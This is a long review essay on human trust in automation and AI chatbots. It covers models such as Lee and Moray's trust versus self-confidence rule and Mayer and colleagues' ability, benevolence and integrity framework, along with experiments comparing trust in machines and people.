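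Patton directly tested the comparison between trust and self-confidence in an experiment that began with 155 undergraduates. They matched barcodes on one side of a screen while watching trucks fill up on the other, and had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of it becoming full. An automatic alert, which was right 86% of the time, could signal when to dispatch a truck. After practising with and without the alert, they chose whether to have it on.

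Students who never turned the alert on had far more self-confidence than trust, and the gap was smallest among those who turned it on at both opportunities. This supports Lee and Moray with a much larger sample. But the students rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice.

The results also raise doubts about when people should be expected to switch to automation. On average, the students rated their self-confidence about one point above their trust on a ten-point scale, yet they chose to turn the alert on more than half the time. These averages don't show how many individual students broke the rule. But a 6 for trust may not mean the same as a 6 for self-confidence, so there is no strong reason to expect people to switch when the two ratings are equal. An alert also leaves the person in charge of the task, so a student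 who is good at spotting full trucks may still want a reminder.

*Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a later thesis from Purdue University, describes a model that treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states and estimates them from what people do and report, instead of using a fixed rule. The model is based on data from 340 participants. The combination of the two states affected their decisions to rely on an autonomous system.

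### Accepting or checking a chatbot's answer

People who use language models can accept an answer, check it, rewrite it or ignore it, so they seldom face a simple choice between automatic and manual control. Checking the answer is often the closest equivalent to taking manual control of the pump.

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Both results are consistent with Lee and Moray's model, if critical thinking is treated as the equivalent of manual control.

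The survey cannot show that self-confidence causes people to check, because it relied on what they remembered and reported. People who like to think of themselves as capable may also like to think of themselves as careful. The survey also covered only tasks for which people had used AI, so it left out cases where people were so self-confident that they did the work alone, which would be the clearest examples of the rule.

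Gao and Lee's distinction between machines that people can and cannot observe unexpectedly implies that excessive trust, as well as distrust, can last. A pump operator learns about the automatic controller by using it, so if she distrusts it and stops using it, her distrust can last. Someone who asks a chatbot for a legal summary sees the answer immediately, but may discover a mistake in it only by checking. If she trusts the chatbot more than herself and stops checking, she stops receiving the information that might lower her trust.

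### Misjudging one's own skill

Lee and Moray's rule depends on people's confidence in their own ability, which may be misplaced. Suppose a machine gets 80% of cases right and a person gets 60% right but believes she gets 85%. Even if her trust in the machine is well calibrated, she will work by hand and make twice as many mistakes as the machine would.

Patton's experiment produced a mild form of this. When the barcodes looked alike, which made the task harder, the students matched 81% correctly, compared with 93% in the easier version, and dispatched 57% of the trucks on time, compared with 63%. They also reported a higher workload. But their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand was hardly different, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 6.6, and they were no more likely to turn on the alert. Patton also cites a route-planning study by De Vries and colleagues (2003), in which people who had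 done badly by hand were no more likely to use an automatic aid than people who had done well.

Lee and Moray's rule can fit these results, since neither self-confidence nor use changed, but it does not explain why self-confidence fails to follow performance. Gao and Lee's model does offer an explanation, though an optimistic one. In the model, while people work by hand, their belief about their own capability moves toward the truth, at a speed that depends on how clear the display is. This may suit a plant where the juice visibly burns, but it suits work such as writing or legal research less well, because people may not learn for months, if ever, whether they did it well.

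The model also covers operators who stop practising. While an operator relies entirely on the automation, she gets no new information about her own skill, and her belief about it gradually returns to its initial level. If her skill declines in the meantime, she will be overconfident when she next takes over, which she is most likely to do when the automation has failed.

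## Ability, benevolence and integrity, from 1995

The 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues covers three judgments a person may make in deciding whether to trust a colleague. These are the colleague's ability, benevolence (whether he wishes her well) and integrity (whether he keeps his word). An operator deciding whether to trust a pump needs to judge only how well it works. Most psychological research on trust in AI now draws on the model, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026).

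In the model, a trustor considers three qualities of the trustee. Ability is the set of skills that lets the trustee get things done in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A dealer who consistently puts profit above everything else lacks integrity in this sense, unless the customer approves of that principle.

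Mayer and colleagues drew these three qualities from more than twenty earlier accounts, one of which listed ten qualities. They pointed out that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* contains a similar set: intelligence, character and goodwill.

### From perception to risk

Suppose an employee has made a serious mistake and is deciding whether to tell her manager. How much she trusts him depends on her propensity to trust and on her views of his ability, benevolence and integrity. If he is new and she knows nothing about him, her trust depends on her propensity alone. Later, her propensity can strengthen the effect of what she learns about him.

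She then compares her trust with the perceived risk, which covers whatever makes the step dangerous apart from the manager himself, such as a round of layoffs. If her trust is greater, she tells him. If he protects her, she will think him more benevolent and trust him more next time. In outline:

perceived ability, benevolence and integrity + propensity → trust → risk taking, if trust exceeds perceived risk → outcome → updated perceptions of the three qualities

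A manager with ability and known integrity might still use what an employee tells him to help the company at her expense. A benevolent manager who doesn't know whom to inform could accidentally harm her career.

### Predictions and clarifications

The model leads to several testable predictions. When people know nothing about a trustee, those with a higher propensity to trust should trust more. Once they know something about the trustee, each quality should contribute to trust even with the other two held constant. Integrity should matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from others. Benevolence should matter more as they see for themselves how the trustee treats them. The outcomes of trusting should affect trust by changing how people perceive the three qualities.

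Mayer and colleagues also argued that a perceived lack of any one quality could undermine trust, though they did not say how low a quality could fall before this happened. The usual statistical tests are poorly suited to this claim. A regression adds up the three weighted ratings, so strong ability can make up for weak integrity. With equal weights, a trustee rated 5, 5 and 1 out of 5 for ability, benevolence and integrity gets the same predicted trust as one rated 4, 4 and 3, though many people would refuse to confide in anyone they rated 1 for integrity.

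In a 2007 follow-up, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis said they meant the model to apply to groups and organizations as well as individuals. They expected people to judge ability and integrity fairly quickly and benevolence more slowly. This could explain why ratings of benevolence and integrity overlap in laboratory studies, where people have had little time to learn whether the other party cares about them. They also described how controls can substitute for some trust. When the risk is too great for the trustor's level of trust, a rule or contract can lower the risk enough for the trustor to go ahead.

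### Motives in a machine

Ability is easy to apply to machines, since a navigation system either finds a good route or does not. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, because wanting what is good for someone seems to require a motive, and keeping to principles seems to require holding them. Mayer and colleagues made a similar distinction in 1995, writing that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to whom he makes himself vulnerable.

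Some researchers drop benevolence and integrity. *Understanding Trust Formation in GPT Services* (Li and Rychkova, 2025) cites an argument by Söllner and colleagues that users cannot rate a computer system's benevolence without assuming that it can decide whether to act in their interest. Researchers can instead ask about technical qualities, such as reliability, or translate the human qualities into information about a machine, as Lee and See did with performance, process and purpose.

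Another approach is to treat benevolence and integrity as qualities of the people responsible for the machine. Evans, Wensley and Akrong (2025), in *Perceived Factors of Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that users who rate an AI system may also be rating its designers, decision-makers or the whole organization.

Many surveys instead measure users' perceptions of the machine. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), for example, defines benevolence by whether a system *appears* oriented toward users' interests and well-being. Some philosophers argue that trusting AI is a conceptual mistake, because real trust depends on capacities that machines lack, such as good will. Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI systems as trustworthy agents even if the philosophers are right. They cite evidence that people find it natural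 to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

This reply justifies using the ratings to predict behaviour, since a mistaken belief can influence what people do as much as a true one. However, it makes calibration difficult. Researchers can compare a rating of ability with the machine's error rate, but they must decide whose motives count before they can say whether a rating of benevolence is too high.

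### Judging the bank along with its software

Roger Mayer, who helped develop the model, later proposed an answer with Munindar Singh. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, they judge an AI system together with the organization that deploys it. Loan software may have no feelings about an applicant, but the bank decides what the software is for and how to use its output. On this view, the system's benevolence depends on how well the bank and its software together take the applicant's interests into account, and its integrity on how well they respect legal and social norms.

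Singh and Mayer broaden benevolence to mean caring about the trustor and people like her, because a loan applicant seldom has a personal relationship with a bank. To show how benevolence differs from integrity, they describe a bank whose AI favours married applicants. A married couple who think this unfair may rate the system low on integrity but high on benevolence toward them.

Their scorecard pairs each of the three qualities with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which gives twelve sets of questions. On transparency, for instance, an assessor would ask whether the system can explain its criteria clearly (ability), whether it reveals them in a way that helps the applicant (benevolence), and whether it reveals them completely (integrity).

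An outsider could investigate these questions, which makes them an improvement on asking whether software is kind. But Singh and Mayer suggest adding up the answers, so a good score for ability could hide a failure of integrity. This conflicts with the 1995 argument that a lack of one quality can undermine trust. Singh and Mayer also present no data on whether applicants judge the bank and its software together.

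### Tests on chatbots and other AI

Lalot and Bertram (2024), in *When the bot walks the talk*, tested the model in two pilot studies with 313 participants and a main study with 1,001. Kern (2025), in *Conversing with chatbots*, a University of Basel article, reports that participants saw sample exchanges between users and a fictional chatbot called Conversea, then imagined using it themselves.

Perceived ability and integrity predicted trust, as did anthropomorphism and propensity to trust smart technology. People who trusted the chatbot more also said they were more willing to use it and to disclose personal information to it. Benevolence mattered less, which is consistent with the model, because the participants had no history with Conversea and Mayer and colleagues expected benevolence to matter little at that stage. A stronger test would follow people through months of real use. It would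 also record what they disclosed, because the model concerns actual risk taking and Lalot and Bertram measured only intentions.

Some participants saw a personalized version of the chatbot Conversea. A personalized chatbot might address users by name and refer to earlier conversations. These participants rated the personalized version as more able and more benevolent than the impersonal one and were more willing to use it, but they did not trust it more. This result is hard to reconcile with the model, because if perceived ability causes trust, raising perceived ability should raise trust too. The increase in perceived ability may have been too small to affect trust, or people may rate a chatbot's ability generously because they already trust it.

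The causal evidence is stronger for integrity. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants considered an AI application in either a low-integrity or a high-integrity condition. Mean trust in a virtual assistant was 2.83 in the low condition and 5.09 in the high one, a gap more than twice the spread within either group. The gaps for a self-driving car and an airline booking app were smaller but still large, at about 1.7 points each. But an application that seems dishonest may also seem incompetent, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of integrity.

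Surveys that estimate all three effects together give conflicting results. Li and Rychkova analysed answers from 124 people, 91% of whom had a degree in technology. Of the three qualities, only benevolence had a significant direct effect on trust. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a Chinese study, used competence, benevolence and integrity to predict the benefits and risks people saw in AI. Competence and integrity were the strongest predictors of perceived benefits, but only benevolence was associated with lower perceived risk.

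| Study | What the ratings predicted | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Rychkova | Trust in GPT services | 0.009 (not significant) | 0.578 | −0.140 (not significant) |
| *Beyond Risk Reduction* | Perceived benefits of AI | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.156 |
| *Beyond Risk Reduction* | Perceived risks of AI | 0.017 (not significant) | −0.198 | −0.019 (not significant) |

The numbers in the table are regression coefficients. Their sizes are not comparable between the studies, which used different questions and outcomes.

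The large coefficient for benevolence in Li and Rychkova's survey is probably due in large part to the questions used to measure it. Some asked whether people would type personal details into a GPT service or use details of their work in a prompt. These questions measure willingness to be vulnerable, which is how Mayer and colleagues define trust itself. The trust questions also had low internal consistency, with a reliability of 0.296, while researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

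Benevolence and integrity were also hard to separate, with an estimated correlation of about 0.87. Overlap of that size roughly doubles the margin of error for each coefficient. The figure for ability was near zero overall, but ability predicted trust more strongly among people with more technical education.

*Beyond Risk Reduction* links benevolence to risk, which raises a different problem. Mayer and colleagues treat perceived risk as separate from the trustee, so believing that an AI system means well should raise trust without changing perceived risk. But when researchers ask about the risks of AI, the trustee is the source of the danger, and it is hard to see how a respondent could judge the risk separately from the system.

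*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) used seven ratings to account for 43.9% of the variation in students' trust. Perceived expertise and ethical compliance were the strongest predictors, similar to the result for ability and integrity in the Conversea study. Benevolence was not among the seven ratings, so the survey could not show whether it mattered.

The importance of each quality may also depend on what the system does. Everett and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. This is plausible and fits Mayer and colleagues' 1995 point that "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" If the weights can differ for every system, though, the model needs to predict them, and it currently predicts only how they change with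 the stage of the relationship.

### One language model, two chatbots

Users of a chatbot may depend on several organizations at once. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) studied a German university's chatbot that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model that also powered ChatGPT at the time. Microsoft hosted it in a Swedish data centre, and the university built an interface with its own name and colours.

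The survey had 526 participants, of whom 116 regularly used both chatbots. Those 116 rated their trust in the university's chatbot at 3.60 out of 5 and in ChatGPT at 3.08, a fairly large difference (0.73 standard deviations). They also had fewer privacy concerns about the university's chatbot and noticed fewer invented facts in its answers. The results were the same among the 68 who had never switched the university's chatbot to another language model.

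Some of this extra trust was reasonable, because the university kept chats out of model training and restricted access to its internal network. It had much less influence over whether GPT-4o invented a reference. When Hannig and colleagues put 50 questions to both systems, the university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't support the belief that the university's version was more accurate. The university's chat window also lacked ChatGPT's warning about mistakes, which may have made users less alert to them.

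Hannig and colleagues found no clear sign that the chatbot's advantage was greatest among people who trusted the university most. It should have been if the advantage came from users transferring their trust in the university to its chatbot. People who trusted the university more also trusted ChatGPT more, which the university had no part in making. A general propensity to trust would explain that pattern better than a transfer of trust from an organization to its product.

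The survey's trust score combined one question about overall trust with one about each of the three qualities, so it does not show whether users thought the university's chatbot was more capable, kinder or more honest. The difference in trust also disappeared in a comparison of 70 people who regularly used only the university's chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT.

The Conversea participants seem to have thought of the chatbot itself as the trustee. Lalot told Kern that they attributed the qualities to the AI directly, not just to the company behind it. But Conversea had no real company behind it, so participants had little besides the chatbot to judge. Users of a familiar product know more about who makes it, and some mention the maker unprompted. In an August 2023 survey of 1,506 people in the United States, one participant called AI "very capable" but was concerned about whoever programmed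 it.

The identity of the trustee matters most when something goes wrong. In the 1995 model, a bad outcome lowers the trustor's opinion of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on which of these she blames. With a chatbot, she must also decide who is responsible. A student who loses trust in ChatGPT over an invented reference might switch to the university's chatbot and get the same language model. Everett and colleagues warn more broadly that describing AI as a trustworthy agent shifts responsibility away from its developers.

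Mayer and colleagues noted that employees may stop doubting a manager's integrity once they learn that he acted on orders. They also noted that strict controls can keep trust from growing, because people credit good behaviour to the controls. By the same logic, users who know that a company trained a chatbot to be polite should give the chatbot little credit for its manners. But people rated the personalized Conversea as more benevolent, which suggests that they do not always reason this way.

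### Belief or liking

A user who rates a system as highly benevolent might believe something about its aims, or might only like it. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) reports that people tend to infer moral qualities, including moral motivation, from a machine's intelligence. If so, benevolence ratings may partly reflect judgements of ability.

*Understanding affective trust in AI*, a dissertation on trust based on feeling, reports that an attempt to raise perceived benevolence with messages about it had no effect. Such messages might well fail to change a general liking for AI, but they might also fail to change a reasoned belief, since people have good reason to discount a claim that a product cares about them.

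The 2023 US survey is better evidence that people hold distinct beliefs about AI's ability and benevolence. Participants rated how capable AI was of various tasks in education, healthcare and the creative arts, and whether it would perform them in the recipient's best interest. Overall, they rated its ability higher than its benevolence. The two questions had different answer scales, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but the pattern also varied by task. Participants considered AI art tools highly capable yet lacking in benevolence, a combination that a general liking for AI would not easily produce. One participant objected that the tools had used artists' work without consent.

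The objection about consent concerns how companies built the tools, so even a distinct belief about benevolence may not be about the machine. To test this, an experiment could give all participants the same chatbot and tell half of them that its owner now earns money by steering users toward advertisers' products. If only the benevolence ratings fell, users would be judging the owner's motives, but if ability ratings fell too, both ratings would look more like measures of general liking.

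## Trust in machines compared with trust in people, from 1996

Muir's model and the 1995 model of Mayer and colleagues both derive from accounts of trust between people. Researchers who apply either model to a machine assume that people trust machines much as they trust each other. Some psychologists think this is largely right, because people follow social rules even with computers. Others think people expect more of machines than of people, and so judge a machine's errors more harshly.

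In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know a computer is not a person. Researchers call this theory "computers as social actors". In one of Nass's experiments, people used a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a different one or on paper, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work when the colleague asks. Lee and See describe a similar result for personality. Dominant people tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred software that gave advice more tentatively.

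Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, put more weight on the differences. In their framework, as summarized in *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust of Perceived Human and Intelligent System Partners* (Elson, Derrick and Merino, 2021), people think of automation as close to perfect and of other people as flawed, so they notice a machine's errors more readily. The framework also bases trust in a machine on its performance and trust in a person on what the trustor knows about them.

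In both accounts, trust can rise with success and fall with failure, but they give different predictions for what happens when a machine and a person make the same mistake. An experimenter can test these predictions by keeping the partner's behaviour constant and changing only whether participants believe the partner is a machine or a person.

### One controller, two descriptions

In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) used a simulated pasteurization plant to compare trust in machines with trust in people. Some participants could hand control of the pump to an automatic controller. Others could hand it to someone they believed was another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump.

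Trust developed similarly whether participants thought their partner was a human or a machine, and it dropped quickly when the controller's performance declined. In the first of two experiments, participants who trusted their partner more also delegated more in both groups, but the link was weaker among those who thought their partner was human. One explanation Lee and See report is that operators feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a colleague.

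In the second experiment, operators who thought they appeared less trustworthy were more likely to hand over the pump, but only when their partner was human. An operator who has just let a vat run dry might feel that her colleague should take a turn, but she has no reason to care how she appears to a controller. Models that describe only the trustor's opinion of the trustee omit this effect.

A label can also affect people's confidence in their own judgement. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which participants judged the direction of moving dots alongside a partner labelled as human or machine. Both partners were computer programs that performed equally well, but participants were less confident when they believed they were working with a machine.

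### Ignoring a better judge

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of countryside. Each photograph appeared for three quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. After each decision, the student saw the answer of an automated "contrast detector".

At the end, the students could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. They chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's. Even among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% chose their own. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of the students explained that they did not trust the detector as much as themselves.

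That is strong evidence of disuse, but it compares relying on a machine with relying on oneself. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) added human aids to the comparison in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet they were more likely to disuse the automated ones. The researchers attributed this to a "perfect automation" schema, a belief that machines do not make mistakes. On this account, a student who has never seen an automated aid work prefers it because she expects it to be perfect. She then gives up on it after a few errors that she would have forgiven in a person.

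In a related experiment, showing students the detector's answer *before* they made their decision changed the result. Their estimated error rate was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right. If they had ignored the detector, they would have done equally well in both cases, unless its mistakes fell on the hardest photographs, so its answers probably influenced them. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse was more common than disuse in this experiment. People who use chatbots also usually see an answer before they have worked out their own.

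### How far trust falls after an error

High expectations alone cannot explain why people would come to trust a machine *less* than a person. Suppose someone's trust starts at 0.95 for a machine and 0.80 for a colleague, and each error moves trust a fifth of the way to zero, as in Gao and Lee's equation. After one error each, trust is 0.76 for the machine and 0.64 for the colleague. Trust in the machine has fallen more but is still higher. If both then perform identically, the gap shrinks, but trust in the machine never falls below trust in the colleague.

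Trust in the machine falls below trust in the colleague only if each error carries more weight when a machine makes it. For instance, if the machine's error closes two fifths of the distance, trust in it drops to 0.57. A person might react this way if she thinks automation either works or is broken, so a single error means it is broken.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that measures high expectations of automation separately from all-or-none beliefs about it. The two were weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs significantly predicted how far trust fell after errors. "Perfect automation" may therefore be a misleading name for the belief linked to this loss of trust.

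More recent experiments cast doubt on the whole pattern. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, gave participants a simulated medical X-ray task and told them their advice came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell and recovered in all three groups, and participants were no less forgiving of the AI than of the people.

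The ranking may help to reconcile the old results with the new ones. If Dzindolet's students thought of a human aid as a fellow student, they had good reason to say they preferred the machine. The preference reverses when the alternative is a radiologist. Participants who compare "machines" with "people" may therefore be largely comparing how much expertise they think each has, which corresponds to perceived ability in the 1995 model.

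Hiring seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support* (Kares, 2023), some participants saw a shortlist consisting mostly of men, a possible sign of unfair bias. They reacted no differently when a machine had supplied it than when a person had. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less from the outset, but they trusted joint decisions by a person and a machine about as much as human decisions. So the idea that people punish machines more severely for errors no longer looks like a general rule, although many articles still repeat it. Lewandowsky and colleagues' finding that trust falls after failures by either people or machines has held up better.

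### More human, more forgiving

De Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, suggested that the two positions might each be right about different machines. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (an animated human figure) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined more slowly when the adviser was more humanlike, and this effect was larger when participants had more reason to be uncertain. The differences between advisers largely disappeared when the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person might.

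This conflicts with the equal forgiveness that Rieger and colleagues found, possibly because their X-ray adviser failed and then recovered, while de Visser's advisers kept getting worse, which gave participants more time to make excuses for them. Rieger's AI also may not have seemed clearly humanlike or clearly not humanlike enough to affect forgiveness.

De Visser and colleagues called the slower decline "trust resilience". Resilience helps when an adviser's errors are temporary, but these advisers were becoming less reliable, so participants who kept trusting the humanlike ones were less well calibrated than those who stopped trusting the computer. A designer who gives a chatbot a face and a friendly apology may be slowing the loss of trust that protects users from bad advice.

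In *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015) paired each belief used to measure trust in people with a counterpart for technology: ability with functionality, integrity with reliability, and benevolence with helpfulness. They argued that the more humanlike a technology seems, the better the interpersonal beliefs should describe trust in it. They compared Facebook with the database program Microsoft Access, which users found less humanlike. Interpersonal beliefs had stronger effects than technology beliefs on outcomes such as people's intention to keep using Facebook, while the reverse was true for Access, though interpersonal beliefs had some effect there too.

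Two products are weak evidence for a rule about humanness. Facebook, unlike Access, is full of people, so a user who rates Facebook's benevolence may be thinking of her friends or the company. If the rule is right, though, benevolence and integrity should be especially useful for explaining trust in chatbots. The study of the fictional chatbot Conversea supports this for integrity but much less for benevolence. A better test would vary how human one chatbot seems and ask users both sets of questions about it.

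### Conflicting advice

In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide. Their automatic systems told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo pilot to descend. The cargo pilot descended, but the Russian crew followed an air traffic controller who told them to descend too, and the planes collided. *In Automation We Trust* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) cites the accident as a case of trusting a person over a machine. The crew might equally have followed the controller because controllers normally give the orders.

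Pearson and colleagues had 126 students choose a route for a military convoy. A map of past bomb sites implicitly favoured one route, while an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, and those who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less. Students with a greater propensity to trust had more trust in both.

In an earlier experiment, 40 people relied *more* on automation when the risk was higher. This does not strictly contradict the result of Pearson and colleagues, because the earlier experiment measured reliance and theirs measured trust. They also used different questionnaires for the officer and the map, so their scores do not show which of the two the students trusted more. As in Patton's experiment, the students gave their ratings after making their choice, so the ratings may partly reflect it. The workload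 result is the weakest, because the answers to the workload questions were barely consistent with one another.

### Games with people and computers

Economists and neuroscientists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately decide whether to cooperate. Together they do best if both cooperate, but each can earn more by betraying a partner who cooperates. James Rilling and colleagues scanned the brains of 36 women while they played. In the first of two experiments, 19 of them played both with people and with a computer, according to Emory University.

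The medical imaging site AuntMinnie reported that participants cooperated less when they knew their partner was a computer, and that the reward centres of their brains were less active. According to Lee and See, part of the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, became active after successful cooperation with either a person or a computer, but part of the striatum, a deeper region involved in reward, became active only when the partner was a person.

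Activity in a reward region does not identify a feeling, let alone trust, and both regions respond to many other things, so the results do not show that cooperation feels good only with a person. The behaviour is easier to interpret. In a later study, *The neural correlates of theory of mind within interpersonal interactions*, Rilling, Sanfey and colleagues scanned people while they played two games with supposed human and computer partners. Computer partners activated some of the brain areas involved in thinking about other minds, but human partners mostly activated them more strongly. That looks like a difference of degree, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people treat computers either exactly like people or merely as tools.

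Experiments with language models have found a similar drop in cooperation. Dvorak and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 3,552 people play five kinds of two-player game. One was the trust game, in which one player sends money that grows on the way and hopes the other will return some. When ChatGPT made the other player's decisions, people were less trusting, less trustworthy, less fair and less cooperative.

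In these games, ChatGPT made decisions for a real person who still received the money, so the players' reluctance cannot come only from thinking that a computer has no use for a payoff. They treated that person worse because a machine was making the choices. This effect disappeared when players did not know whether they faced ChatGPT or a person. People had difficulty telling the two apart, so the label seems to have mattered more than anything ChatGPT did.

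### What the label does to advice

Labels also affect how people respond to advice. Schneiders and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, asked people how willing they would be to act on legal advice written by lawyers or by a language model. In two experiments, people were more willing to act on the language model's advice when they did not know the source, but this preference did not appear when they knew who had written it. In a third experiment, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so the preference does not depend on the texts being indistinguishable.

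Elson and colleagues told 48 students that a human survival expert would help them rank objects by their usefulness in a desert and on a reef, but the expert was a chatbot. To make the risk feel real, they also said the students would lose their course credit if they got fewer than 75% of the rankings right. Afterwards, students who still believed their partner was human reported more trust than those who had decided it was a chatbot.

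Students' belief that their partner was human may not have caused their trust. They took signs of expert knowledge as evidence of a human partner, so impressive advice could have led them both to trust it and to think it came from a person. The students who saw through the story had also just discovered that the experimenters had lied to them, which may have lowered their trust. They recognized the chatbot by its fast replies, stiff tone and sensitivity to wording. Language models still reply quickly but no longer show most of the other signs.

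Elson and colleagues cite a study that separates appearance from identity more cleanly. People rated a human adviser on video as more trustworthy than an avatar, but it made no difference whether they thought a person or an AI was controlling the avatar. As Reeves and Nass would expect, people responded to the face regardless of what they thought was behind it.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the original politeness experiment, in which people rated a computer either on the machine itself or elsewhere, and found no sign that they were still polite to it. Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. The effect may instead have always been weaker than it first appeared, and a single failed replication cannot show which explanation is right.

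The experiment also can't settle how people treat chatbots, which reply in sentences and often ask users to rate their answers. It would be easy to repeat with a chatbot. Half the participants would rate the chatbot inside the conversation and the other half on a separate form. If the two groups gave the same ratings, that would count against the theory even for the machines it seems to fit best.

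### Three differences, reconsidered for chatbots

Lee and See named three differences between trust in people and trust in automation. The first is that automation has no intentions except those of its designers. They still expected people to attribute motives to machines as machines became more sophisticated and began to speak.

Chatbots seem to support that expectation, but they have weakened the other half of the argument, because designers do not choose a chatbot's replies the way an engineer sets a pump controller. They train it toward general aims, and it can behave in ways they neither planned nor wanted. Whether or not this means a chatbot has intentions of its own, its designers' intentions are a poorer guide to its behaviour than they are for a pump, so a user who considers only what the company wanted will miss some of what could go wrong.

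The next difference is symmetry. Two people who work together each know something about whether the other trusts them, and they adjust their behaviour accordingly. A pump controller does the same thing whether or not the operator trusts it. But if a user tells a chatbot that she doubts an answer, its next reply may contain a correction, an apology or new reasons, and a chatbot with memory can take her doubts into account in later conversations.

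This restores only part of the symmetry. The chatbot's output now depends on the trust the user expresses, but a colleague also has a reputation to protect and may lose something if the user stops trusting him. It is also unclear whether users care how a chatbot judges them, which is the concern that set human partners apart in the pasteurization plant. Repeating Lewandowsky's second experiment with a chatbot that remembers the operator's mistakes would help answer this. The games with ChatGPT suggest that people still feel less obliged to a machine, even when they believe it is deciding on someone else's behalf.

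The remaining difference, which also came up in the pasteurizer experiments, is that operators often know a machine's purpose before they see it run. Lee and See did not consider this difference fundamental, because people in temporary teams also have to trust each other before they have a track record to judge by.

Most people hear about a chatbot before they use it, and what they hear could lead them to trust or distrust it at first. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* gives early users of ChatGPT as an example of people who assume that a new machine is perfect, but adds that they may have trusted it because they stood to gain so much from it. By contrast, Elson and colleagues cite older research in which people began by distrusting automated systems.

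With long use, a chatbot that remembers past conversations can come to resemble an acquaintance, and trust in it could then develop in roughly the order Muir expected. But a company can replace a chatbot's language model overnight while keeping its name, manner and memory of the user. The chatbot's past behavior may therefore be a less reliable guide to its future behavior than a colleague's would be, because a different model may have produced it.

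## Trust in models of technology adoption, from 2003

In most of the experiments described so far, participants already had a machine and had to decide how far to rely on it. Researchers in business schools studied what makes people take up a new system in the first place, and for years their standard model did not include trust.

Davis (1985) developed the technology acceptance model in his MIT doctoral thesis, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*. In the model, a person's intention to use a system leads to use, and that intention depends on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much she thinks the system would help with her tasks, and perceived ease of use is how little effort she thinks it would take. This is the same chain from belief to behaviour that Lee and See later borrowed for trust, although many versions of the model leave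 out the attitude step between belief and intention.

In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) tested questions about the two beliefs on 152 users of four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program, and at 0.85 with how much they expected to use one in future. Perceived ease of use correlated less strongly, at 0.45 and 0.59. Davis's regressions suggested that ease of use might affect use indirectly, because people find a program more useful when it takes less effort.

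### Trust in an online shop

An online shopper deals with a website and also with a company that could misuse her card details. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) therefore added trust to the technology acceptance model (TAM) in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*. They surveyed 213 business students about the shop where the students had last bought a book or CD online, and measured trust as beliefs about the shop's ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability.

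Gefen and colleagues expected trust to affect intention directly, because a shopper who trusts the company can stop worrying about fraud. They also expected trust to make the website seem more useful, since a good search page is of little use if the books a shopper orders never arrive. Similarly, a chatbot may save a user no time if she has to check every answer.

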